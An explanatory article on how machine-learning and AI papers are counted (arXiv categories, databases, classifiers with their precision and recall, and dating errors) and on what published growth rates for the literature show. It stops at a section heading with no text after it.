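# The growth of the machine-learning literature and what it shows about the pace of AI research

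## What is being counted when people count machine-learning papers?

Machine learning is the part of computer science that studies programs that learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Today's chatbots and image generators are products of it. Machine-learning researchers report their results mainly in papers, which describe a method, an experiment or a proof so that others can check it and build on it. The number of these papers has risen for decades, and people cite the rise as evidence about how fast AI is advancing, when much more powerful systems might arrive, and how much effort goes into making them safe.

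All of these uses depend on counting papers, which is harder than it looks. One piece of research can exist in four or five copies, under two titles, with dates in different years. Two people can therefore count the same field carefully and get different totals, and sometimes different growth rates.

### From preprint to proceedings

Many machine-learning papers first become public as preprints, which are papers posted openly before, or without, peer review (checking by other specialists). Researchers usually post them on arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free public server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. Cornell University later ran it, and since July 2026 it has been an independent nonprofit. Under arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, moderators check that a submission is appropriate and on topic, which is a much lighter test than peer review. arXiv reports in *Monthly Submissions*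 (2026) that it had received 2,980,812 submissions by 12 March 2026, in physics, mathematics, computer science and several other subjects. Even this total depends on what is counted, since it excludes 2,431 articles that arXiv imported from elsewhere and 156 that it deleted.

Most sciences publish reviewed work in journals, but machine learning publishes much of it through large annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit full papers, reviewers score them, and the accepted ones appear in the conference's proceedings. The conferences also host workshops, which cover narrower topics and usually have shorter papers. NeurIPS's *Downloads 2025* lists 75 events, including workshops on music, wireless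 networks and animal communication, and ICLR's *Downloads 2026* has a similar range. A count of "NeurIPS papers" may or may not include workshop papers.

A hypothetical paper shows how much a count depends on such choices. A team posts the paper on arXiv in November 2024 under machine learning and cross-lists it under statistics. In April 2025, the team presents a four-page version at an ICLR workshop. ICML rejects the full paper, so the team rewrites it under a new title, and it appears at NeurIPS in December 2025. A journal publishes a longer version in 2026.

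| Way of counting | What the paper adds | Year |
|---|---|---|
| New arXiv papers, each once | 1 | 2024 |
| Totals of arXiv categories, added up | 2 | 2024 |
| Main-conference papers only | 1 | 2025 |
| Conference and workshop papers | 2 | 2025 |
| Journal articles only | 1 | 2026 |
| A database that recognises every copy as the same work | 1 | depends on which copy supplies the date |
| A database that misses a match | 2 or more | spread over 2024 to 2026 |

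Conference and journal counts leave out work that appears only as a preprint, and arXiv counts leave out work that was never posted there. The counts also differ in timing, because a surge of new research shows up on arXiv a year or so before it reaches the proceedings. An arXiv count can also rise without any increase in research, because more researchers have started posting there.

### Categories and cross-lists

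arXiv sorts papers into subject categories with short codes. The main one for machine learning is cs.LG. According to arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*, it covers all aspects of machine-learning research and is also a suitable home for applications of machine-learning methods. A paper that uses a standard algorithm to forecast floods can therefore sit beside one that proposes a new algorithm. Computer vision (cs.CV), language (cs.CL) and robotics (cs.RO) have categories of their own. The category cs.AI has the name of the whole subject, but its definition excludes machine learning, vision, robotics and language, so it is a poor proxy for what the public means by AI.

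Each arXiv paper has one primary category, and its authors may also cross-list it in other categories so that readers of those categories see it. arXiv tells authors in *Crosslisting articles* that more than one or two cross-lists are rarely appropriate, and that it removes bad ones. The overlap is still considerable. arXiv has two categories named Machine Learning, cs.LG in computer science and stat.ML in statistics, and the first three papers in *Authors and titles for stat.ML in Feb 2023* belong to both.

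For computer science as a whole, arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* gives 136,823 articles and 15,395 cross-lists. Adding the two makes 152,218, about 11% more than the articles alone. It is easy to include cross-lists without noticing. The listing *Authors and titles for December 2025* opens with a total of 12,036 entries, three fewer than the month's 10,905 articles and 1,134 cross-lists combined.

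Leaving out cross-lists can also miss relevant papers. One of the December entries applies generative AI to metasurfaces, a kind of engineered optical material. Its primary category is optics, in physics, so a count of computer-science articles omits it, while a sum of the physics and computer-science listings counts it twice. Category codes don't settle whether it should be classified as a machine-learning paper.

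### Bibliographic databases

To count papers beyond arXiv, people use bibliographic databases, which are searchable catalogues of papers with their titles, authors, dates and citations. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, used four of them and describe how they differ. Clarivate's Web of Science is the most selective. Elsevier's Scopus is broader, and Digital Science's Dimensions is meant to include as many publications and types of publication as possible. Unlike the other three, Microsoft Academic used the search engine Bing to collect its records from publishers' websites.

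None of these catalogues contains only papers. Web of Science has 44 document types, including news items. Bornmann and colleagues used a copy of Microsoft Academic with some 212 million records, of which about 77 million had no document type.

Microsoft discontinued its catalogue in 2021, and a free one, OpenAlex, adopted the final dataset. OpenAlex's *Works Overview* explains that the catalogue's basic unit is the "work", which can be an article, a dataset or a dissertation. OpenAlex groups copies into works. If two copies share a permanent identifier, such as an arXiv number or the DOI code that publishers register for an article, OpenAlex treats them as the same work. Otherwise, it compares titles and authors' names by approximate matching. A copy that matches nothing becomes a new work, so the invented team's change of title could produce a double count. OpenAlex had about 329 million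 works, whereas its *Locations* puts the number of copies at about 650 million, so counting copies by mistake would roughly double the apparent size of the literature.

The year a paper is assigned can also depend on which version is used. OpenAlex uses the publication date of a work's primary version, generally the one closest to the publisher's final text, and warns that other copies may have appeared earlier.

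The study by Bornmann and colleagues is a fair test of such a system. Its preprint dates from December 2020, a library record gives 7 October 2021 for the journal version, and the University of Zurich hosts a further copy. One piece of research therefore has three copies and could be counted in either of two years. Two of its three authors had also written an earlier, different paper with the same main title.

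### Annual counts, cumulative counts and growth

The annual count is the number of papers that appear in one year. The cumulative count is the number that have appeared by the end of that year. A share is a field's papers as a percentage of all the papers in some larger set. The growth rate is how quickly a count rises in proportion to its size, and the doubling time is how long the count takes to double at that rate.

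With a count of N1 at the start, N2 at the end and t years between them, the growth rate is

g = ln(N2/N1) / t

where ln is the natural logarithm, and

doubling time = ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g.

Suppose a field published 2,000 papers in 2015 and 16,000 in 2024. The ratio is 8, its natural logarithm is 2.079, and dividing by nine years gives g = 0.231. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.231, or 3 years. This matches a count by hand, since going from 2,000 to 4,000, 8,000 and then 16,000 takes three doublings in nine years.

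The g in this formula is a continuous rate, which is slightly lower than the year-on-year percentage that most people quote. That percentage is e^g − 1, or 26% a year here. Bornmann and colleagues use the percentage, so their formula for the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + percentage rate), which gives the same answer. Hardly anyone would notice a mix-up between the two rates at 4% a year, but at 26% using the wrong one gives a doubling time of 2.7 years instead of 3.

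A growth rate calculated from only the first and last years is also sensitive to errors in either year's count. Databases take time to add papers, a delay called indexing lag, so the count for the latest year tends to be too low. If the database had recorded only 12,000 of the latest year's 16,000 papers, the same field would seem to double every 3.5 years. Fitting a line through all the years makes the estimate less sensitive to any one of them.

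Cumulative counts need particular care because they keep rising even when annual output is flat or falling. If the invented field had always grown by 26% a year, it would have produced about 77,600 papers by the end of 2024. If its output then stalled at 16,000 papers in 2025, the cumulative count would still rise by 21% that year.

Growth by a constant proportion each year is exponential. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. It has this shape wherever the chart ends, so the apparent take-off is uninformative. Analysts therefore prefer a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. If the number of papers after t years is N = N0 × e^(gt), then ln N = ln N0 + gt, which is a straight line whose slope, g, is the growth rate. If the line starts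 to bend downwards, the growth rate is falling, even if each year still brings more papers than the last.

### How fast science as a whole grows

The study of such curves goes back to Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science. Discover's *The Science of Science* describes how he kept the volumes of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in his bedroom while he was a young mathematics instructor in Singapore in the late 1940s. When he stacked them by decade, starting from 1665, the heights of the stacks rose exponentially. In a 1951 paper, Price plotted the growth of a single specialised literature on a logarithmic graph and found a nearly straight line from about 1760 to 1880. He cautioned that near the start of the curve, with only ten papers or so in total, the sample was too small to support firm conclusions, however regular it looked. The same caution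 applies to any small field.

Derek J. de Solla Price made the general claim about the growth of science in his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth* recounts that Price measured the size of science by the number of journals and found that it had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. He did not think this could last. He wrote that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*). He expected growth to follow an S-shaped curve, rising fast and then flattening out towards a ceiling.

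Bornmann and colleagues had far more data. They combined cumulative counts from four databases, the longest of which goes back to the seventeenth century, and fitted a single constant growth rate up to 2018. It came to 4.10% a year, a doubling every 17.3 years. This plain exponential fitted better than an S-curve for all publications together, though the S-curve did slightly better for the physical and technical sciences alone. A series of exponential periods with different rates fitted best by a wide margin: 2.87% a year until the end of the Napoleonic wars, 5.62% during the industrial revolution, 3.78% from 1881 to 1952, which includes both world wars, and 5.08% since then, a doubling every 14 years. Price's ceiling does not yet appear in these figures.

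Estimates of growth vary with the database, the period and whether the count is annual or cumulative. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, the earlier paper with the same main title, found growth of 2.96% a year in Web of Science from 1980 to 2012, a doubling time of about 24 years. Milojević, writing for the OECD, cites estimated doubling times of 9 to 15 years and finds the fastest growth just after the Second World War. Four to five per cent a year is a reasonable working figure for science as a whole. For the physical and technical sciences, which include computer science, Bornmann and colleagues found 5.51% a year since the war.

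A field's growth means little unless it is compared with the growth of the scientific literature as a whole. At 4.1% a year, the literature grows by about half in ten years, so a field whose output also grew by half has only kept pace. At the post-1952 rate, the literature grows roughly twelvefold in fifty years, so a field with ten times as many papers as it had half a century ago now makes up a smaller share of the total. More researchers, universities and journals increase the number of papers in almost every discipline, and a raw count doesn't separate this general growth from growth specific to the field.

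A field's share of the literature grows at the field's own rate minus the rate of the whole literature. For the invented field, with science growing at 4.1% a year (a continuous rate of 0.040), that is 0.231 − 0.040 = 0.191. Its share doubles about every 3.6 years and its raw count every 3 years, so most of its growth remains after allowing for the growth of science. Both numbers should come from the same database and be of the same kind, such as two annual figures. A share of arXiv, for example, measures a field against the disciplines that post there, and that mix has changed a good deal as computer scientists have joined the physicists.

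## How is a paper judged to be about machine learning?

To calculate a growth rate, analysts must first decide which papers to count. They cannot read hundreds of millions of records, so they rely on a classifier, a rule or trained model that accepts or rejects each paper based on its record. The count depends heavily on which classifier they choose. In *Identifying AI Research* (2023), Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, tried four classifiers on the same 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. About 5 million publications passed at least one classifier, but only 595,000 passed all four.

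These classifiers were built to detect AI research in general, which includes machine learning but also older subjects such as planning and knowledge representation. Many published counts also cover all of AI, because machine learning is hard to separate from the rest of it. A count of "AI papers" is therefore somewhat larger than a count of machine-learning papers from the same source.

### Precision, recall and the true count

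A classifier's precision is the share of the papers it selects that belong to the field, and its recall is the share of the field's papers that it selects. Accepting only papers with "machine learning" in the title gives high precision but low recall, while accepting every computer-science paper gives fairly high recall but low precision.

Suppose a classifier selects S papers, of which C are correct, and the field really contains T papers. Then

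precision = C / S

recall = C / T

So C equals S × precision, and it also equals T × recall. Setting these equal and solving for T gives

true count = selected count × precision / recall

Schoeberl and colleagues tested a keyword search on arXiv papers and found that it had a precision of 79% and a recall of 62%. If such a search selects 10,000 papers, 7,900 of them belong to the field. Those 7,900 are 62% of the field, so the field has about 12,700 papers. When precision and recall are equal, the search wrongly includes as many papers as it misses, so the total is right even if half the selected papers are wrong.

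A steady error distorts the measured size of a field but not its growth rate. An error that changes over time can make a field seem to grow when it hasn't. Suppose a field published exactly 10,000 papers every year from 2015 to 2024, and an analyst counts them with search terms drawn up in 2024. The search's precision is 80% throughout, but its recall is 40% for 2015, when researchers used other words, and 60% for 2024. It selects 10,000 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 5,000 papers for 2015 and 10,000 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 7,500 for 2024. The field therefore seems to have grown by half, or 4.6% a year, which is about as fast as science as a whole.

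Correcting both years with an average recall of 50% doesn't help. The counts become 8,000 and 12,000, and the false growth is still there. The analyst needs a separate recall figure for each year, which brings both counts back to 10,000. Taking logarithms of the formula gives the general rule:

apparent growth rate = true growth rate + growth rate of recall − growth rate of precision

The same drift in recall would make a field that really doubles every 3 years seem to double every 2.5.

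An analyst can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the selected papers. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on papers that the classifier did not select. Analysts usually test the classifier on papers whose field is already known, such as arXiv papers with their categories or the proceedings of AI conferences. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a classifier finds 50 of 100 known machine-learning papers, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If it selects 5,000 papers with 80% precision, the true number of machine-learning papers could be anywhere from about 6,700 to 10,000.

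### Categories chosen by authors

The simplest way to classify arXiv papers is by category code, which a paper's authors choose and arXiv's moderators check. The analyst lists the relevant codes and selects every paper that has at least one. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, listed six subjects: artificial intelligence, language, vision, machine learning, multi-agent systems and robotics. From 2010 to 2019, 85,670 papers had one of these as their primary subject. Another 21,710 were cross-listed under at least one of them, for a total of 107,380. The six subjects' separate totals add up to 134,023 because many papers appear under more than one.

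The treatment of cross-listings matters even more for machine learning alone. cs.LG or stat.ML was the primary subject of 30,175 papers, and including cross-listings raises the total by 75%, to 52,909. The added papers have a different primary subject, such as vision. Whether they count as machine-learning papers depends on whether the analyst wants to measure the field's own research or everything that draws on it.

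Errors typically come from the analyst's choice of subject codes. Dunham and colleagues left out neural and evolutionary computing, an obviously related subject with 2,942 papers. The omission made little difference, because 39% of those papers also appeared in one of the six chosen subjects and the rest would have added less than 2% to the total. A more serious limit is that the method works only for papers on arXiv.

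### Keyword search

A keyword search finds every paper whose title or abstract contains at least one term from a chosen list, so it works on any database that holds titles and abstracts. CSET's list has 104 English and 35 Chinese terms. Its compilers searched for a few obvious phrases, looked at which other terms occurred in the papers they found, and kept those that tended to appear in relevant work. The list includes "random forest" and "support vector machine", which are machine-learning methods, but also "image processing", which covers a lot of work that involves no learning.

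Searches for machine-learning papers typically err by missing relevant ones. CSET's search found only half of the papers from 13 leading AI conferences. Schoeberl and colleagues explain that the titles and abstracts of technical papers often contain only obscure terms. Authors writing for specialists don't need to say that their subject is machine learning. Adding general words such as "algorithm" would catch more of these papers but would also include much of the rest of computer science.

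Words with several meanings cause the opposite error. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched OpenAlex for 255 terms and collected 4.9 million publications. They had to drop "neural network" in neuroscience, where it can mean a network of living cells, and "GPT" in pharmacology, where it stands for glutamate pyruvate transaminase, an enzyme used to test for liver damage.

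Their list includes linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods. They included these deliberately, to see whether newer methods were displacing older ones. As a result, a medical study with an ordinary logistic regression counts as machine learning, which few doctors would expect. Their figure of 4.9 million is a reasonable count of papers that mention any of these techniques, but a poor measure of the size of the machine-learning literature.

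Ezugwu, Oyelade and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Research Trends in Africa*, searched part of Web of Science for "machine learning" and its variants. To avoid missing papers, they included misspellings such as "machine learnig" and "maching learning", and missing spaces, as in "machine learningmethods". They kept only papers with a match in the title, abstract or author keywords. This excluded papers that matched only through Keywords Plus, search terms that Web of Science takes from the titles of the works a paper cites. With those terms included, a paper on hospital management could match simply because its bibliography lists a machine-learning article.

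Experts can disagree about which terms identify a paper as being about AI. Dunham and colleagues report that the publisher Elsevier gathered 800,000 candidate terms from textbooks, syllabuses, patents and news coverage and cut them to 797. The outside experts it consulted could not agree on a set that was both broad enough and specific enough to AI, so Elsevier's own staff scored the terms and the company trained a model to weigh them. Dunham and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested it on arXiv papers, where it had a precision of 74% and a recall of 49%, compared with 76% and 43% for CSET's plain search.

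### Ontologies and fields of study

One way to identify AI papers is to use an ontology, a list of topics that records how they are related, for example that one topic is part of another. The best-known user of this approach is the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds AI papers in OpenAlex with the CSO Classifier, whose ontology contains 15,000 computer science topics and 166,000 relationships between them.

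The classifier first searches a paper's title and abstract for exact matches with the names of topics. It then looks for topics that the text implies but does not name, using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. Finally, it removes topics that fit badly with the others and adds the broader areas that contain the remaining topics. It can therefore assign a wider field to a paper that names only a particular kind of neural network.

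The output is a set of topics, and a paper can have several. This improves recall, since authors need not name their field, but one wrong match low in the hierarchy can also bring in a wrong broad area. The larger problem is that people misread the output. The AI Index assigns topics to the AI papers it has found and gives these figures for 2024, when there were 257,890 papers in all (the last two columns follow from its counts):

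| Topic | Papers with the label | Share of papers | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 195,890 | 76% | 37% |
| Computer vision | 118,490 | 46% | 22% |
| Pattern recognition | 59,050 | 23% | 11% |
| Natural language processing | 52,990 | 21% | 10% |
| Generative AI | 34,210 | 13% | 6% |
| Five other topics | 68,530 | overlapping | 13% |

The text of the AI Index gives machine learning's share as 37%, which is almost certainly its share of topic labels rather than of papers. The ten topics together have 529,160 labels, about two for each paper, and machine learning has 195,890 of them, or 37%. As a share of AI papers, the figure is 76%. The percentages that Stanford HAI gives for vision, pattern recognition and language also match shares of labels.

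Shares of labels are particularly misleading over time, because adding a new topic can lower another topic's share without changing how many papers are about it. Machine learning has 37% of the labels, but it would have 39.6% without the generative-AI label.

Fields of study, a related system, began in Microsoft Academic. A program represents each field by numbers derived from Wikipedia articles and the academic sources they cite, does the same for each paper, and measures how close the paper is to each field. Schoeberl and colleagues accepted a paper if AI or machine learning was among its three closest subfields. This method found only 44% of the conference papers, the worst result of the four classifiers. An encyclopaedia's description of a field often matches the specialised language of its latest research poorly.

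### Classifiers trained on labelled papers

An analyst can train a model on examples instead of writing a rule. Dunham and colleagues started with SciBERT, a language model already trained on the text of scientific papers. They trained it further on the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers, with the arXiv categories as the correct answers. The model could then classify papers that have no arXiv category, such as those in Web of Science. On a tenth of the arXiv papers, held back for testing, it identified AI research with a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%. By 2023, a newer model and a larger training set had raised these to 89% and 87%.

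Papers on machine learning specifically were much harder to identify. The SciBERT model for the machine-learning categories had a precision of 79% but a recall of only 47%, so the true number of papers would be about 1.7 times the number it selected. The models for language and vision did far better. Those fields have a distinctive subject matter, whereas machine learning is a set of methods used in papers on almost any subject.

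A model that is precise on arXiv may be less precise in a database where fewer papers are about AI. About one in ten papers in Dunham and colleagues' arXiv data was about AI. In a set of 1,000 of these papers, the general model would find 85 of the 100 AI papers and wrongly accept about 17 of the other 900, giving a precision of 83%. If it made mistakes at the same rate in a database where only 3% of papers are about AI, it would find 25 or 26 of the 30 AI papers in a set of 1,000 and wrongly accept about 19 others, so its precision would fall to 58%. Web of Science covers many disciplines with little or no AI research. Dunham and colleagues partly avoided this problem by excluding the categories that were unlikely to overlap with arXiv's, but as a result they could not count applications in fields such as agriculture.

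The test papers can also be faulty, because the test treats everything at the 13 conferences as AI. The 2023 classifier found 81% of these papers, and Schoeberl and colleagues list five that it missed. One is a NeurIPS paper on distributed optimisation, a mathematical topic closely tied to how large models are trained, and this looks like a real error. Another, from a conference on the World Wide Web, measures trade on the Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace. Most people would say that the classifier was right to reject it, so some of the missing 19% is due to the test.

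### Clusters of papers that cite each other

Papers on the same subject tend to cite each other, so a program can sort them into clusters using citations alone. CSET's Map of Science contains more than 120,000 such clusters. To find AI research, Schoeberl and colleagues ran the 2019 text classifier on the English papers in each cluster and the keyword search on the Chinese ones. If the tools identified most of these papers as AI research, every paper in the cluster counted as AI, including those in languages that neither tool could process.

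Classifying papers by cluster causes errors because either all of a cluster's papers count as AI or none do. If a cluster has 100 papers on crop diseases and 45 use machine learning, none of the 45 count because they are not a majority. If 20 new papers join and 16 of them use machine learning, the total reaches 61 out of 120, and the whole cluster counts as AI. The number of AI papers then rises by 120, although only 16 new ones have appeared and 59 of the 120 are not about AI.

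Recalculating clusters can also change them. CSET's *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters* notes that an August 2021 update used a more stable clustering method and renumbered every cluster, so the numbers in the earlier analysis no longer match the map.

The table compares the four CSET classifiers. Its last column gives the number of papers each one selected from the 72.6 million, after applying the correction formula with that classifier's scores on arXiv.

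| Classifier | Papers selected | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Recall on conference papers | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 79% | 62% | 50% | 3.17 million |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 80% | 64% | 44% | 3.40 million |
| Trained classifier | 2.71 million | 89% | 87% | 81% | 2.77 million |
| Citation clusters | 1.73 million | 89% | 72% | 76% | 2.14 million |

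The four corrected counts would be about equal if the arXiv scores held for the whole collection, but they range from 2.1 to 3.4 million, proportionally as far apart as the uncorrected counts. The formula is sound, but it needs precision and recall measured on the same kind of papers as those being counted, and nobody has measured them for most of the world's literature. Even methods with equal totals can select different papers. Fields of study and the trained classifier each selected 2.7 million papers but had only 56% of them in common.

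The trained classifier performs best, and Schoeberl and colleagues recommend it for papers in English. But it had an advantage on the arXiv test, because it learned from arXiv categories and the test used the same categories as the correct answers.

The choice of classifier also affects comparisons between countries. Papers with an author at a Chinese institution made up 35% of the AI papers from citation clusters and 44% of those from the keyword search, while the American share was 13% or 14% regardless of classifier. Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020), in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, had already shown that a simple model of national competition in AI depends strongly on the data and the method used to identify AI research.

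### Language models that read titles and abstracts

An analyst can also give a general-purpose chatbot a paper's title and abstract and ask whether the paper is about AI, without supplying a list of terms or labelled examples. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) tried this in *AI on AI* with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They wrote nine versions of the instructions, varying the chatbot's role (reader, researcher or expert) and the amount of guidance about doubtful cases. Both models' answers matched the arXiv categories 94% of the time, compared with 96% for a classifier trained on those categories.

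Accuracy can be misleading when few of the papers are about AI. In the arXiv test set that Schoeberl and colleagues used, 37,136 of 234,353 papers were about AI, so a program that rejected every paper would have been right 84% of the time. Precision and recall are more informative, since that program would have a recall of zero for finding none of the AI papers.

Because running a chatbot on millions of papers is also expensive, Toney-Wails and colleagues used the GPT labels for a sample of about 76,000 OpenAlex papers to train a cheaper classifier. On papers from the 13 AI conferences, it scored 82%, nine points higher than their classifier trained on arXiv labels. The gain may be partly due to the weakness of that second classifier, since CSET's 2023 classifier, which also learned from arXiv labels, had found 81% of the papers from the same conferences.

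*When AI Meets Science* (2026) uses a language model in two stages. The model first extracts the sentences in an abstract that describe the study's methods. It then checks only those sentences for AI methods and lists any it finds. This should prevent a paper from counting merely because its opening sentence mentions the rise of AI. The procedure tests whether a paper's authors used AI rather than whether the paper is about AI, so a paper on soil chemistry can count.

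When a chatbot labels the papers, the wording of its instructions determines what counts as machine learning. Some of Toney-Wails and colleagues' instructions asked for the AI label only when the model was confident, which should raise precision and lower recall. A newer model may also label papers differently under the same instructions. Switching models partway through a series of yearly counts could therefore create an artificial jump, so it's safer to relabel all the years with one model.

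### When the vocabulary changes

Researchers keep changing the names for their work. Much of what is now called machine learning was once called "pattern recognition", a term still in the name of a leading computer vision conference. "Deep learning", meaning learning with many-layered neural networks, became common in the 2010s, and "large language model", or "LLM", in the 2020s. A search for "deep learning" therefore makes the field look almost new in the 2010s, although people had already been training neural networks for decades.

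Dunham and colleagues measured this effect using English keywords they drew up in early 2019. They scored the search separately for each year's arXiv papers with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is high only if both are. The score was highest for 2019, at 0.61, and declined steadily going back in time. If lower recall caused the decline, the search undercounted papers from earlier years and exaggerated the growth up to 2019.

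For later years, the same list is likely to understate growth, because it contains neither "large language model" nor "transformer", the design on which most of these models are built. A paper from 2025 that describes its subject only in those words doesn't match. Adding the new terms raises recall for recent papers but not for those from 1995, which may restore the exaggerated growth. It can also lower precision, since "transformer" has had another meaning in electrical engineering for over a century. Schoeberl and colleagues tried two less laborious ways of updating the list, but the original terms did better in their tests.

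Trained classifiers can also do worse on older papers. Toney-Wails and colleagues collected arXiv's AI papers from 2010 to October 2022, and 80% dated from 2018 or later, so a model trained on such a collection has few examples of how people wrote in 2010. Dunham and colleagues attribute the SciBERT classifier's better scores on recent years largely to this imbalance. For studies of change over time, they suggest comparing the results of a single model with those of separate models for each period. If the literature appears to grow at different rates in the two sets of results, the classifier is probably responsible for some of the measured growth.

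### Wrong dates, duplicates and gaps

Even with a perfect classifier, a paper can end up in the wrong year. arXiv stores the date authors first posted a paper and the date of its latest revision. The economist who blogs as paulgp points out that using the revision date by accident creates a large false increase in recent papers. Suppose authors post 1,000 papers every year and revise 30% of them for the last time in the following year. Each year's count then loses 300 papers to the next year and gains 300 from the year before, so it stays at 1,000. The latest year has gained 300 but not yet lost any, so it shows 1,300, a false increase of 30%. With the correct dates, he found that machine-learning papers on arXiv grew by 18% a year from 2022 to 2024 and at the same rate from 2024 to 2026.

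Duplicate records can also make a literature appear to grow. A database that covers both preprints and journals might fail to match one in ten pairs of copies. If 20% of a field's 10,000 papers have a preprint, the database would count 10,200 papers. If that share rose to 80%, it would count 10,800, or 6% more, with no increase in research. CSET removed duplicates when it merged its six sources, which included arXiv, Web of Science and a large Chinese database. Removing them matters more each year as more authors post preprints.

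Indexing lag affects some kinds of papers more than others. Stanford HAI notes that a database may list a paper as a preprint before it records the journal or conference, so a count of conference papers can be too low for the latest year even when the total is complete. The publication counts in the AI Index's 2026 edition end in 2024.

Gaps in the records matter most for comparisons. In the same report, 39% of AI papers from 2024 have no known country, a sudden rise that probably reflects a change in the data. China's share is 17.8% of all the papers but 29% of those with a known country. Both figures may be wrong, because the papers with no known country may not resemble the others. The AI Index and CSET's trained classifier also leave out papers that aren't in English, although 15% of the publications in CSET's collection appear only in other languages. CSET's *Counting AI Research* stresses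 that where a work appears, and in what language, can change the result.

Méndez Isla and colleagues warn that OpenAlex's figures for 2002 are unreliable. Crossref, through which publishers register DOIs, had reindexed records, and a backlog of conference proceedings from the 1990s ended up dated 2002. Growth rates measured from 2002 are therefore likely to be too low, and those measured up to 2002 too high.

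## How fast has the literature grown, and is it slowing down?

Estimates of how long the AI literature takes to double range from under two years to about ten, mostly because people count different things over different periods. The number of papers in broad databases has grown moderately, while the leading conferences and the AI categories on arXiv have grown several times as fast. There is little sign that any of them is levelling off. Growth has slowed in parts of the field, but from a very high rate, and it has recently sped up again at the conferences and in arXiv's main machine-learning category.

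### The main series

In one of the broadest counts, Stanford HAI's AI Index, the number of AI papers rose from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. That is growth of 8.8% a year, or a doubling every 8.2 years. Science as a whole has grown by about 5% a year since the 1950s. At these rates AI's share of the scientific literature grows slowly, doubling about every 20 years. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) find slightly slower long-run growth, with AI publications and patents doubling every ten years.

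The number of conference papers has grown much faster. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, a rise of 29% a year. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 2025 papers, from 21,575 valid submissions, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a compilation of conference data, lists 90 accepted papers for 1987, so the number accepted at NeurIPS grew by an average of 11% a year over the 38 years to 2025.

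ICLR has grown fastest recently. It accepted 1,573 papers in 2023 and 5,355 in 2026, according to *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, received 16,092 submissions for 2026, 24% more than the year before, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

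People often quote a doubling time of 23 months for AI papers on arXiv. The figure comes from *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022), which plotted the number of papers per month in four categories: cs.AI, cs.LG, stat.ML and cs.NE (neural and evolutionary computing). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) supports it with a different method, using a program to identify deep learning papers on arXiv from their abstracts. The number of these papers grew almost sixfold in five years, which also means it doubled about every 23 months.

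The most recent arXiv figures come from a preprint by the physicist Carlo Contaldi (2026), who fitted growth rates to monthly submissions from January 2022 to November 2025. An AI model retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction, so the results deserve more checking than usual. His count for September 2026 is within 3% of arXiv's published total, and his growth rate of 17.7% a year for cs.LG nearly matches the 18% that the economist paulgp found independently.

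The table gives yearly percentage growth and the doubling time that follows from it.

| Source | What it counts | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | AI publications | long run | 7% | 10 years |
| Stanford HAI | AI papers in OpenAlex's computer science | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| Paper Copilot and NeurIPS | Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 1987–2025 | 11% | 6.5 years |
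| Conference totals | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2025 | 29% | 2.75 years |
| Kommersant | Papers accepted at ICLR | 2023–2026 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Computer Vision Foundation | Submissions to CVPR | 2025–2026 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Krenn and colleagues | Monthly papers in four arXiv categories | data from 1992–2020 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* | Deep-learning papers on arXiv | five years in the 2010s | 43% | 1.9 years |
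| Contaldi | arXiv, cs.LG (machine learning) | 2022–2025 | 18% | 4.3 years |
| Contaldi | arXiv, cs.CL (language) | 2022–2025 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Contaldi | arXiv, cs.AI | 2022–2025 | 47% | 1.8 years |
| Contaldi | arXiv, all computer science | 2022–2025 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Contaldi | arXiv, everything else | 2022–2025 | 8% | 8.9 years |

CSET also has a yearly series, which covers journal articles, conference papers, working papers and preprints from 2016 to 2024. Many readers see it in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), where the world total counts some papers more than once. CSET counts a paper once for each country where its authors work, and Our World in Data adds up the countries, so a paper with authors in China, Britain and Canada counts three times. If the share of papers with authors in two countries rose from 20% to 30%, this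 total would grow by 8% even if researchers wrote no more papers than before.

### Why the rates differ

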